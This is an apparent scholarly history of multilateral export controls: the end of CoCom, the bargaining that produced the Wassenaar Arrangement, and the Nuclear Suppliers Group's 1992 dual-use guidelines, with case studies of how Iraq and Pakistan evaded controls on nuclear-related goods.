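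## The end of CoCom and the bargains that made the Wassenaar Arrangement

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, CoCom lost its main target. Its members had already begun to relax their controls, and in 1993 they decided to close the committee. They then spent more than two years negotiating a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town near The Hague where most of the talks took place.

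### Why the members did not reform CoCom

NATO, also a Cold War institution, survived by taking on new tasks. CoCom had started to do the same. In the early 1990s it set up a Cooperation Forum and was shifting its focus from the communist states to the spread of weapons in general.

Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, gives several reasons why the members gave up CoCom. They were increasingly worried about their firms' competitiveness, and many felt that the United States dominated the committee. The US government had come to think that the embargo was hindering market reforms in Russia and China and the conversion of Russian arms factories to civilian work. The countries that CoCom had targeted saw it as a relic of the Cold War, which made it awkward to seek their cooperation through it.

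The unanimity rule was probably another obstacle. If Russia had joined on the old terms, it could have vetoed American exports. An American diplomat who had handled CoCom business in London warned in 1989 that 30 or 40 countries would struggle to agree on every case. The members could hardly have enlarged CoCom without dropping the veto, and with its target also gone, little of the old committee would have remained.

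Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. The American delegation to Wassenaar traced the decision to the summit between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded an end to CoCom. Most of the accounts Lipson consulted say that Washington first tried to save CoCom by offering further reforms, including a cut in its own controls on information technology in September 1993. The dates do not fit this version well, because Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state who coordinated the American side of the talks, told the Senate that Washington had proposed a new, broader mechanism to its allies in the middle of that year, before the September cut.

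CoCom's members agreed that they still needed some form of control. After the 1991 Gulf War, they had discovered how far Iraq's weapons programmes had progressed, partly with goods from their own firms.

### The "NoCom" years

CoCom's 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to replace it with a "New Forum". They hoped to have the replacement ready by the time CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but it was not ready until July 1996. Some people called the interval "NoCom". CoCom's staff reportedly reached their last day without knowing whether they would have a role in its successor.

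Members kept controls in place in the meantime by using the CoCom lists in their national licensing. A German toolmaker still needed a licence from the German government, which could now grant it without the other members' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) dates this change to January 1994. Members had therefore lost their veto over each other's sales before the negotiators had settled anything, and a government that wanted it back would have had to persuade all the others to give up a freedom they already had.

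Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without joining it entered the talks: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Frans Engering, the Dutch official leading the negotiations, said in October 1994 that he expected to finish by the end of the year. Instead, the December meeting ended in deadlock over Russia.

### Russia's admission and its contracts with Iran

Russia announced in January 1994 that it wanted to join. That spring, American officials said they would oppose its admission as long as it sold weapons to Iran. Russia already had contracts to supply Iran with submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft, and its decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors made the dispute worse.

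At the December meeting, Washington reportedly pressed for starting the new regime without Russia. The European governments refused because they thought a regime without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were less worried about Iran and would have admitted Russia first and settled the arms sales later.

If the regime excluded Russia, a major arms exporter, buyers whom the members refused could go to Moscow. But once Russia joined, Washington would lose most of its leverage, and Russia could block any rule aimed at its own sales.

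Vice President Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, settled the matter in June 1995. Russia promised not to sign new arms contracts with Iran or sell it equipment for nuclear reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Russia could complete its existing contracts, which Chernomyrdin said would take a few years. The United States dropped its objection, and in September Russia joined the talks along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Russia had only three months to influence the text before 28 governments agreed on 19 December to establish the arrangement.

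A Russian official, Pyotr Litavrin, later wrote that the United States and Canada had delayed Russia's entry to win political concessions. Davis (1996) gave a similar American account in *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, crediting Russia's commitments to the decision to make responsible arms sales a condition of membership. But Russia had made those commitments in a bilateral agreement with the United States. The Arrangement's founding text does not mention them, so the other members had no formal part in holding Russia to them.

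### No veto over other members' sales

According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the participants seemed to favour controls as strong as CoCom's veto, or the American dominance that had come with it. Paul Freedenberg, who had run export controls in the Reagan administration, told Congress in January 1995 that because the allies resented that dominance, the United States had no choice but to accept a less disciplined organisation.

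The United States asked instead for prior notification, under which a member would tell the others about a sale before making it. The others would have had time to argue against the sale but no power to stop it. Davis conceded that no other country had supported the idea. France, Germany and Russia opposed even a version limited to arms sales to regions of concern.

The Americans put some hope in a smaller group of the six main arms suppliers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia), who were to consult each other more closely. The United States proposed that members give each other timely notice of major weapons shipments. By early 1995 the French and Russians were resisting American conditions in this group too.

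The new regime kept the consensus rule only for its own decisions, such as changes to the lists.

### No named targets

The United States wanted the regime to target Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea by name. Most other governments preferred a general aim, such as regional stability, with each member deciding which buyers threatened that aim. France and Germany still opposed naming countries in April 1996.

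The dispute was substantive, since even close allies disagreed about which buyers were dangerous. Lipson cites a comparison of the lists of sensitive destinations kept by Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The lists covered 73 countries in total, but only 28 were on all four.

The founding text does not name any target countries, but all the founding members had national policies against supplying arms to the four countries, and Washington said it would insist on the same from later applicants. The four were targets because of these parallel policies, which members could interpret differently. In January 1996 Davis said that the policies covered arms and sensitive technology for military purposes, and complained that European firms were still selling high technology to Iran for civilian use. By December she was telling reporters that the members all had common policies of not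 transferring arms or dual-use goods to Iran (Davis 1996, *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting*). This was probably a loose summary rather than a sign that the Europeans had changed their minds.

The same disagreement affected what members would report. Washington wanted the reports to concentrate on sales to unstable regions, but other members objected to singling out any region, so members report on sales to all non-members. Davis pointed out that this gave the United States more information than its own proposal would have.

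Members have sometimes agreed to name a country in a public statement. In December 1996, after some European opposition, they declared that none of them supplied arms to the parties fighting in Afghanistan. Two years later, most members wanted to bar arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, but they could not reach consensus.

### When to report an undercut

The first plenary, in Vienna on 2–3 April 1996, broke down over undercuts, in which one member sells what another has refused to sell. The delegates accepted that members could do this, but disagreed about when they had to tell the others. Russia wanted to report after completing the sale, while the other delegations wanted a report when the government issued the licence. For a large machine, waiting until the sale was complete could delay the report by many months, leaving little to discuss because the buyer would already have the machine.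 "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one delegate said. The United States refused to set up the secretariat until Russia gave way.

Reporting refusals also has commercial value, because every other member government learns from a denial notification that a particular buyer wants a particular machine and has just lost a supplier. One press report claimed that Moscow insisted on using this information to find customers for its own exporters. Many Russians suspected the United States of using export controls to capture Russia's arms markets. The founding text requires members to keep the information, and any use they make of it, confidential, but they cannot check whether a trade ministry has passed it to an exporter.

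When the plenary resumed on 11 July, delegates feared that another deadlock would end the project. Engering had stepped aside in frustration, and Staffan Sohlman of Sweden took over. The Russians accepted the April text, and 33 states, including Argentina, South Korea, Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine, founded the arrangement. The delegates still could not choose between an American and a German to head the secretariat, so the chairman of the plenary ran it himself.

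### The lists and the reports

Members call the founding document the "Initial Elements". They have amended it several times, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contains the July 2014 version. They also review the control lists regularly, and agreed on changes as recently as December 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

Wassenaar has a munitions list and a dual-use list. The negotiators started from national lists that went back to CoCom and lifted controls on less sensitive goods. Members must control everything on the lists, wherever the buyer is, so an exporter may need a licence even for a sale to another member. A footnote in the text records a reservation by Russia and Ukraine, which regard the munitions list only as a reference for choosing dual-use goods to control. France shared this reservation until 2009.

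The basic dual-use list has two annexes for goods that need closer attention:

- The Sensitive List began with more than 100 items, including machine tools, computers and telecommunications equipment.
- The Very Sensitive List covers the items most critical for military use. Members promise "extreme vigilance" in licensing them, by whatever criteria each thinks right. The US Commerce Department, in *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, interpreted this as excluding the items from several standing permissions to export without a licence, with limited exceptions for the European Union, Japan and Canada.

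What a member has to report depends on the list:

| Goods sold to non-members | Refusals | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use items in neither annex | Totals, twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive items | Each one, within 60 days and preferably 30 | Totals, twice a year |
| Eight categories of arms | No regular report | Deliveries, twice a year |

The arms categories came from the UN's register of conventional weapons, which governments had designed for tanks, warships and other heavy equipment. The United States wanted to add ground-to-air missiles in 1996, but others refused. In 2003 members added an eighth category, small arms, which includes ground-to-air missiles that one person can carry. Larger ground-to-air missiles were still exempt in the 2014 text.

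The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary* pointed out that Wassenaar members had to report sales of night-vision equipment on the dual-use list to civilians, but not sales of similar equipment on the munitions list to armies. Japan and Switzerland, which mainly exported dual-use goods, tried to correct the imbalance but failed because some members would not accept new reporting duties.

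### A lathe that one member refuses and another sells

Suppose a trading company in a non-member state orders a lathe from a Norwegian manufacturer and says it is for a maker of irrigation pumps. The lathe is on the Sensitive List. Norwegian officials suspect that the real customer is an arms factory, and they refuse the licence on 1 March 2027.

Norway has until 30 April to notify the other 41 members. The notification should describe the lathe and give the names and addresses of the trading company and the supposed end user, the stated use, and the reason for the refusal.

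In September the same company orders an almost identical lathe from an Italian manufacturer. Italian officials can look up the Norwegian notification and consult Norway, but Wassenaar's rules do not require them to do so. (If the lathe were also on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, Italy would have to consult Norway before approving the sale.) The officials find the story about the pumps convincing and issue a licence on 1 October.

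Italy now has until 30 November to tell all the other members that it has approved an "essentially identical transaction" to one that another member refused within the past three years. The manufacturer can ship the lathe in the first week of October, so it may be running in the buyer's factory before Norway hears of the sale.

Italy would not owe even this late notice if it approved the sale after 1 March 2030, because the three years would have passed. It would also owe no notice if the lathe were on the basic list but in neither annex, and Norway would then report its refusal only as part of a six-monthly total, without the buyer's name. If the order came through a new intermediary, Italian officials would have to decide whether the transaction was still "essentially identical", a phrase the Initial Elements do not define. Italy's ordinary reports would not reveal the undercut either,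 because they give the type of goods, the quantity and the destination country but not the buyer.

Davis expected the system to prevent inadvertent undercuts and to make governments approve only sales they were prepared to defend to the others. Norway's notification might well prevent an inadvertent undercut, since it can reach Rome before Italy decides. Italy's notice comes after the decision and can only embarrass the Italian government. Lipson thought the undercut rule would work only if it led members to consult each other seriously before the sale was final.

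### What members reported

Members exchanged data for the first time in September 1996. Thirty of the 33 reported their arms deliveries, but only half reported their dual-use transfers, according to Walkling's *Wassenaar Members End Plenary; First Data Exchange Falls Short*. Several members, including Russia, Ukraine, Slovakia and Bulgaria, had not yet passed the necessary laws. The exchange was also voluntary, so the gaps are better evidence of poor preparation than of unwillingness to comply. All 33 had reported their 1995 arms transfers to the United Nations, where the procedure was already familiar.

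American officials said that participation was much better in the next exchange, in March 1997, but the members published no figures. The reports also did not necessarily lead members to discuss difficult cases. At the December 1996 plenary, members reportedly did not discuss Russia's plan to sell S-300 anti-aircraft missiles to the Greek Cypriot government, which the United States and Turkey had called destabilising.

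The United States tried to strengthen the rules in December 1999. It proposed that members report individual sales instead of totals, include every listed item in their reports, and report many exports in advance. It also proposed a "no undercut" rule, which would have forbidden a member to sell goods that another had refused to sell. Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the proposals. Two years earlier, France and Russia had opposed going beyond exchanges of information.

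There is little evidence on how often members have undercut one another since then, because their notices are confidential. *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that Wassenaar and the other regimes often lacked the basic information needed to tell whether their actions were working. Some members did not share complete or timely information about the licences they had refused and approved. A government cannot report that it has undercut a refusal it never heard about, so an undercut rule depends on that information.

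### Security, self-interest or norms

Lipson used Wassenaar to test three theories of why states cooperate:

| Explanation | Why states would join an export control regime |
|---|---|
| Security (realism) | They face a common threat, or a dominant state makes them join |
| Self-interest (neoliberalism) | They gain from a bargain that none could achieve alone |
| Norms (constructivism) | They think that responsible states control their exports |

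Security concerns explain the end of CoCom better than they explain the creation of Wassenaar. The common threat had disappeared, and the members could not agree on a new one. American leadership mattered, but a dominant United States would presumably have obtained prior notification and a list of targets. Lipson conceded that France and Russia may have resisted stronger rules partly to limit American power.

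Self-interest explains some of the eagerness to join. A South Korean official expected membership to bring more trade in advanced technology, including supercomputers. Lipson's difficulty with this theory was that it does not explain why the members disagreed about what kind of problem they were solving. The United States thought each government would be tempted to cheat by taking orders the others had refused, so the regime needed monitoring. The Europeans thought governments mainly needed to harmonise their policies, after which few would have a reason to cheat.

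Lipson concluded that all three explanations contributed, but that norms mattered more than traditional security analyses would suggest. He thought norms best explained why Wassenaar was so large and open in principle to any state that met its criteria. He also cited research suggesting that Russia cooperated in the early 1990s because its leaders wanted their country to belong to the West.

Lipson's evidence for norms is weaker than his case against the other two theories. Self-interest can also explain the size of the group, since, as he acknowledged, a suppliers' agreement works poorly if it leaves out a major supplier. The bargain over Iran looks more like a trade than a sign that Russia had accepted the group's norms, because Russia gave up future contracts to gain admission and then held out for a weaker undercut rule.

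Lipson also thought that states with imperfect records might improve by working alongside the others, and saw this as a reason to admit some of them. Russia is the obvious test, and its record has been discouraging. It helped block the stronger rules in 1999 and has since used its veto to keep new items off the list. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland may be better examples, but they also joined NATO and the European Union, so it is hard to credit Wassenaar with any change in their behaviour.

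## Nuclear suppliers, Iraq's procurement and the 1992 dual-use guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada had agreed to provide the reactor before the IAEA existed, so it came without safeguards. Until then governments that sold nuclear equipment had mostly set their own conditions, and the test persuaded several of them to agree on common ones.

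*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government files, traces the idea to a discussion that July between Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and his planning staff. The Zangger Committee had nearly finished its own list of nuclear goods, but the list was an interpretation of the NPT, which France had refused to sign. The United States therefore invited France, Britain, Canada, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to talks in London outside the treaty. French officials were willing to stop suppliers from offering easier conditions to compete for sales, but they would not accept a permanent institution or anything resembling CoCom.

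### How the trigger list works

The seven governments agreed on most of their guidelines by early 1976 and admitted eight more countries over the next two years. They had met in secret, but press leaks were making them look like a cartel, and exporters needed to see the rules in order to follow them. At the members' request, the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978.

Suppose that in 1980 a Swiss company wanted to sell a machine for loading fuel into reactors to a country without nuclear weapons. The machine was on the trigger list because it was designed for reactors and had little other use. Before approving the sale, the Swiss government had to get the buyer's government to promise not to use the machine for nuclear explosives. The buyer also had to accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved, protect it from theft, and hold any later purchaser to the same terms. The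 guidelines were vaguer about the most dangerous plants, those that extract plutonium or enrich uranium, and asked suppliers only to exercise "restraint" in selling them. (Enrichment makes uranium usable in most reactors and, if taken far enough, in bombs.)

The safeguards covered what the supplier had sold and the nuclear material produced with it. A buyer could therefore run an inspected reactor on one site and an uninspected plant of its own on another. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all the buyer's nuclear activities, before any sale. In the summer of 1975 British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did. But France considered the NPT discriminatory and did not want to make its exports depend on the treaty's terms.

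Britain then suggested that any plant handling safeguarded material should come under safeguards. American officials doubted that this would work, but hoped the French would dislike it enough to accept a compromise. The French did not accept one, and the 1978 guidelines left out full-scope safeguards.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

After September 1977 the group did not hold another full meeting until March 1991. Stewart found two main reasons. France opposed further meetings because it expected developing countries to suspect the suppliers of colluding against them. The United States, now under President Carter, was preoccupied with stopping the extraction of plutonium, and had started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle to make its case. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, told Stewart that the study had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards.

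Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, gives a blunter explanation in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. He thought some suppliers had resisted stricter conditions because they wanted the sales. Stewart's account explains well why the meetings stopped, but the American study was over by the early 1980s, so commercial interest probably better explains why they did not resume. Six members had individually adopted full-scope safeguards by 1978, while Japan waited until 1989 and West Germany until 1990. Some governments tried to reopen the question in the mid-1980s but failed.

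During these years Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium with fast-spinning centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had obtained centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco, ran the programme and bought many of its parts from European suppliers. Most of these parts were ordinary industrial goods that the trigger list did not cover. Members had discussed these "grey area" goods in London but had never seriously tried to agree on controls.

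Stewart reports that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, though the memorandum he cites dates from March 1978. Inverters regulate the electricity supply to motors in lifts and many other machines, and some can also run centrifuges. Britain did not decide to control their export until autumn 1978. A trade official agreed reluctantly, because he doubted that the control would work and feared that it would harm ordinary trade. Britain then asked for the same control from 11 other governments whose firms made, or might be able to make, inverters. Some countries adopted controls on dual-use goods over the following years, but slowly and with varying coverage.

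Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting, but his own evidence gives some reason for doubt. British officials chose to approach governments separately partly because they feared that the Soviet Union, a member of the group, would exploit the matter politically. Coordination would also have come too late to stop Pakistan from getting started, since it had working centrifuges by 1978, though perhaps not too late to slow the construction of a full plant.

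### How Iraq bought what it needed

Iraq, unlike India and Pakistan, had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material it declared. In 1981, a few months after Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor, a senior Iraqi physicist reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein that Iraq could stay in the treaty and build a bomb in secret. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed more than 20,000 people over the next decade and cost $7 billion to $10 billion.

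Iraq had little chance of openly buying an enrichment plant. Instead, it bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make items on the trigger list, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*. Suppliers would have needed safeguards to sell Iraq a centrifuge, but they could often sell it the metal and machine tools for making one as ordinary industrial exports.

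Iraq's purchasing is unusually well documented because, after losing a war, Iraq had to explain its purchases to inspectors, who checked its answers against suppliers' records. Much of the public evidence comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, in case studies by its president, Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, and on its website exportcontrols.info. Iraq's own statements need some caution. United Nations (1997) records that Iraq first denied that its intelligence service had helped with clandestine purchases, then said that the service's share had been very small when inspectors produced Iraqi documents showing otherwise.

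Iraq's central purchasing office mixed the goods that different projects wanted so that no order resembled the needs of a nuclear programme. It placed the orders through state firms and trading companies with innocuous names, some of them run by the programme's own staff, as exportcontrols.info's *Illicit Procurement Infrastructure* describes. It also secretly bought companies in Europe. In 1987 its agents used a chain of holding companies to buy a leading British toolmaker, later called Matrix Churchill. Many of the network's purchases relied on credit from the Atlanta branch of an Italian state bank, which lent Iraq $2.16 billion without its head office's permission.

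H+H Metalform, a small German maker of metal-forming machines, shows how a supplier could become dependent on Iraq. The company's total sales were about a million marks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq offered it a contract worth 27 million marks. German banks refused to finance the work, and Iraq lent the company 5.5 million marks and secretly took a half share in it. Albright wrote in 2001 that the Iraqis had never tried to influence the company. A later account, exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*, attributes that claim to one of the owners and cites trial evidence that Iraq's representative had directed policy at board meetings.

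That October the firm applied to export a machine to Iraq, saying it would make parts for milk and oil separators. The German licensing office ruled that the export did not need a licence. The machine was for missiles, though H+H also supplied tools and advice to Iraq's centrifuge programme. The firm filed about 20 such applications in three years, all claiming civilian uses.

The licensing office had fewer than 100 staff, none with expertise in missiles, to decide about 100,000 applications a year, or more than four per person every working day. Officials told H+H that it did not need its "own CIA" to check what customers said. They also mentioned that a firm could split an order into several harmless-looking applications, even where the law required a single one. In 1994 a German court sentenced H+H's two owners to less than three years each and partly blamed the export control system.

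Iraq seems to have had little need to deceive some larger companies. In 1987 Iraqi officials asked two German firms for a foundry, supposedly to process tungsten. Khidir Hamza, who led the delegation, recalled that the firms knew the purpose was not peaceful and helped to devise cover stories, though this is his word against theirs. He also reported that Iraq turned down the $120 million offer, partly because so many foreigners would have had to visit the site. Iraq later bought foundry equipment piece by piece from several countries, using the German bid as a guide. In this case the risk of exposure seems to have hindered Iraq more than the need for a licence.

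The American system also let sensitive goods through. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of American licences for exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, found that the Commerce Department had broken its own rules by not sending nuclear cases to the Energy Department for review. Front companies for every known Iraqi nuclear, chemical and missile site had bought American computers.

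### What the inspectors found

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and give them up. In April Iraq declared 23 buildings at its main research centre and one uranium-processing site. It left out its enrichment plants and the site where it planned to develop and make weapons.

Inspectors arrived on 15 May. Iraq had buried most of the equipment from its largest enrichment project, then dug it up and moved it around by convoy. When inspectors traced it to a military camp, guards stopped them at the front gate while trucks left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors took photographs. Iraq kept denying that it had worked on nuclear weapons until October, after the inspectors had seized a large collection of documents. It released much more information in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen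 its weapons programmes, left the country.

According to IAEA reports quoted in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, inspectors blew up buildings with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of sensitive alloys. Yet they found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

Export controls had therefore failed to stop Iraq from equipping a very large programme. It is much less clear whether they helped keep Iraq from making a bomb. Iraq also had trouble using what it bought. One H+H manager said Iraqi technicians depended on constant help and opened workshop windows, which let sand blow onto precision machines. The war and the embargo interrupted the programme before anyone could see how soon it would have succeeded.

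### From The Hague to Warsaw

The suppliers met again on 5–7 March 1991 in The Hague, with all 26 governments that had adopted the 1978 guidelines attending. They called the meeting informal, partly because a Soviet official had argued that the group should not reconvene without important customers such as India. Moscow turned out to welcome the meeting, however.

Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's secret programme as the main reason for the revival, but the Hague meeting ended two months before the first inspectors reached Iraq. Strulak recalled that in late 1990 suppliers were coming to agree on the need for dual-use controls, and that the war made the need urgent. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that wrote the new rules, also denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but gave the war much of the credit for the early agreement. The inspectors' findings that summer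 and autumn probably made it harder for any government to resist the controls. CoCom was also dropping some nuclear-related goods from its own list, which would have left those goods without common controls.

The working group met four times over nine months. Governments tried to protect commercial interests in particular goods, and some also had military interests. The British Ministry of Defence worried that if the rules applied to sales to countries with nuclear weapons, Britain would find it harder to buy equipment for its own weapons programme.

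On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, 27 states adopted guidelines for dual-use goods and a list of "some 65 items", as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced. The rules took effect at the start of 1993. They formed a second part of the guidelines and left the trigger list as the first:

| | Trigger list (Part 1) | Dual-use list (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use | Industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme |
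| Main condition | IAEA safeguards, at first on what the supplier sold and since 1992 on all the buyer's nuclear activities | An export licence, which governments should refuse if the risk of diversion is unacceptable |
| Promise required | The buyer's government will not use the goods for explosives | The goods will not go into explosives or nuclear plants outside safeguards |
| Checks after the sale | IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material | No routine inspection |

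Factories all over the world use dual-use goods, so suppliers could not make IAEA inspections a condition of sale and had to judge the buyer beforehand.

### How officials are meant to judge a dual-use sale

The basic principle is that governments should not approve the sale of a listed item for use in nuclear explosives, or in nuclear plants outside safeguards, in a country without nuclear weapons. They should also refuse if there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to such a use, or if the sale would conflict with the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. An official can therefore refuse a suspicious order without proving what the buyer intends.

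A later text, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, tells officials to consider these questions, among others:

- Has the buyer's country joined the NPT or a similar treaty, with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities?
- If it has not, does it have nuclear plants outside safeguards?
- Do the goods suit the stated use, and does that use suit the buyer?
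- Will the goods go into an enrichment or reprocessing plant?
- Do the government's policies support non-proliferation, and does it meet its obligations?
- Has the recipient bought goods secretly or illegally?
- Has the end user been refused goods before, or diverted an earlier purchase?

Under the guidelines, the supplier's government should obtain a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be used before approving a sale. It should also get an explicit assurance that neither the goods nor any copy of them will be used in nuclear explosives or in a nuclear plant outside safeguards. If the buyer's country has not adopted the guidelines, the government should get a promise that nobody will send the goods to a third country without the supplier's consent.

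A separate memorandum set up annual meetings, exchanges of information and denial notifications, which oblige members to consult before approving an export that another member has refused. The notices were slow to reach other members at first, and by 1994 members were moving to a computerised system.

### The new rules and a shipment of steel

One of Iraq's most important purchases was 100 tonnes of a very strong steel for centrifuges. Manufacturers also use this steel for aircraft parts and transmission shafts. In 1988 a French dealer told an Iraqi official that he was having difficulty getting an export licence, but offered to find another supplier. He introduced the Iraqis to Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman in Britain. Iraq signed a contract with a Saudi company, and Malik ordered the steel from an Austrian manufacturer, Boehler.

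Because of a loophole, Austrian law did not require a licence. A former inspector who investigated the sale said that Boehler believed Malik was buying for Pakistan. The steel left Antwerp in May and June 1989 as "tool steel", went to Dubai and continued to Iraq by road. Nobody faced prosecution over the sale.

The 1992 guidelines would have closed the loophole, since the steel is on the dual-use list and Austria had joined the group at the end of 1991. Boehler would have needed a licence, and officials would have asked who would use the 100 tonnes of steel and where. If the answer was Pakistan, they would have had good reason to refuse, because Pakistan was outside the NPT and had an unsafeguarded enrichment plant, which Malik had previously supplied with the same kind of steel.

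Iraq would have looked better than Pakistan on some of these tests. It was a party to the NPT, its declared nuclear material was under safeguards, and nobody outside Iraq had yet proved that it had an enrichment plant. Officials could still have rejected an honest application naming Iraq because of its secret purchasing and because the steel did not fit any plausible civilian order, but only if they knew about the purchasing and had time to check the order.

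A denial notification might have helped if France had refused the first dealer and told Austria. But the dealer may never have filed an application. Even if he had, the notice would have named an Iraqi buyer, while the Austrian order came from someone who seemed to be working for Pakistan. An alert official might have noticed two unusual requests for the same steel within a few months, but the duty to consult might not have applied because the sales would have looked different on paper.

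The rules would have been weakest if the buyer lied convincingly. The Saudi company could have signed a false statement that the steel was for its own factory and promised not to re-export it. If Austria had believed this, the shipment could still have gone through Dubai to Iraq. UNMOVIC, a later UN inspection body for Iraq, reported that Iraq's purchasing network could use false certificates issued in the names of third parties.

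Three German experts also helped Iraq's centrifuge programme in ways that a licence requirement for steel could not have blocked. They supplied classified drawings, identified suppliers and showed Iraqi engineers how to solve problems in building and testing the machines. The dual-use list covers related technology as well as goods, but licensing could not stop these secret transfers, just as it had not stopped Soviet espionage.

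### Safeguards, unlisted goods and stronger inspections

At Warsaw the members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards before any significant new nuclear export to a country without nuclear weapons. They allowed exceptions for the safety of existing plants and let suppliers honour existing contracts. Agreement was much easier than in the 1970s because France had decided in 1991 to join the NPT and because most other members already had some version of the rule.

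The suppliers began requiring full-scope safeguards mainly in response to countries such as India and Pakistan, which openly kept some nuclear plants outside safeguards. The requirement would have done little to stop Iraq, which had already accepted such safeguards and hidden its other activities. But the Iraqi scandal in effect helped the suppliers settle a debate that had begun over India. Members soon worried about compliance, after Russia arranged in 1994 to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement.

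The 1992 guidelines allowed each government to apply the same tests to unlisted goods. This mattered because buyers can learn from any list which goods to avoid ordering openly, and Iraq had already shown that it could build listed items from unlisted ones. But applying the tests to unlisted goods remained optional until members added a catch-all clause in 2004, and the clause helped only if the exporter or the government knew something about the buyer. H+H's owners knew enough from the drawings Iraq had given them, according to the court, but they concealed it from the licensing office. Germany responded to its scandals by giving the licensing office far more resources and requiring companies to set up strict internal checks.

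The third change was in inspections. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared, so it inspected Iraq's main research centre without discovering the weapons programme. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA more about its nuclear research and manufacturing, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

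The protocol also requires states to report exports of specified nuclear equipment, so inspectors can compare what one country says it sold with what another says it has. This equipment comes from the trigger list, so the IAEA would not routinely learn of a sale of dual-use steel. Each state also chooses whether to accept the protocol, so a government planning a secret programme can decline it, though refusing attracts suspicion.

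### Whether the controls worked

The best evidence that nuclear export controls hindered Iraq comes from the last years before the war, when Western governments were becoming stricter. Iraqi managers worried that they would lose time and money trying to buy controlled goods. They set up a joint committee with the intelligence service, which in July 1990 was still planning new front offices abroad and expected to spend months on ordinary purchases before trying sensitive ones. This suggests that the controls caused delay and extra cost, but Iraq invaded Kuwait before the extent became clear.

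Safeguards also stopped at least one transaction. In 1989 an Iraqi team asked Chinese officials for help with centrifuges. The officials said they would help only if Iraq involved the IAEA, and the Iraqis dropped the request. China was not then a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so this was a success more for the principle of selling only under safeguards than for the group.

Khan said in 1999 that Pakistan's nuclear programme had depended mainly on front companies, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. The Soviet Union's illegal purchases cost it far more, though the comparison is rough, because Khan was boasting and a commission does not include the cost of delays or bad parts. If his figures are even roughly right, evading the nuclear controls of the 1970s and 1980s was cheap.

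Some buyers used the same methods as Iraq after the reforms. One obtained valves for a reactor in Iran from an Indian company by telling it that they were for a firm in Turkey, according to King's College London's *Illicit procurement of German and Indian valves*. *U.S. Targets Procurement Network Supplying Machine Tools to Iran* (Mairson and Lincy, 2019) describes an American case against a scheme to send controlled equipment to Iran through Dubai between 2015 and 2018, with forged shipping papers and several freight companies to hide the destination.

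King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* describes a case in which controls worked better. The American government refused a licence to export controlled aluminium to a company in the United Arab Emirates. The company's owner then allegedly tried to get the metal through Belgium and Malaysia, possibly for Iran, and American authorities arrested a businessman who they said had helped him. The refusal forced the buyer into a more complicated scheme that investigators could detect.

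Such cases are a biased sample, since the public mostly learns of schemes that failed or were exposed. Iraq is the main exception, because inspectors also saw its successful purchases. But nearly all of those purchases came before 1992, so they are much better evidence of what the old rules missed than of what the new ones prevent.

The effect of the 1992 guidelines is hard to measure statistically. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a comparison of the years before and after 1992 would rest on a handful of programmes. The Cold War ended and several countries joined the NPT at about the same time, so any change would be hard to attribute to export controls. A count of denial notifications might show which goods buyers were trying to get, but members keep the notifications confidential. Even a complete count would omit orders that buyers never placed because they expected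 a refusal.

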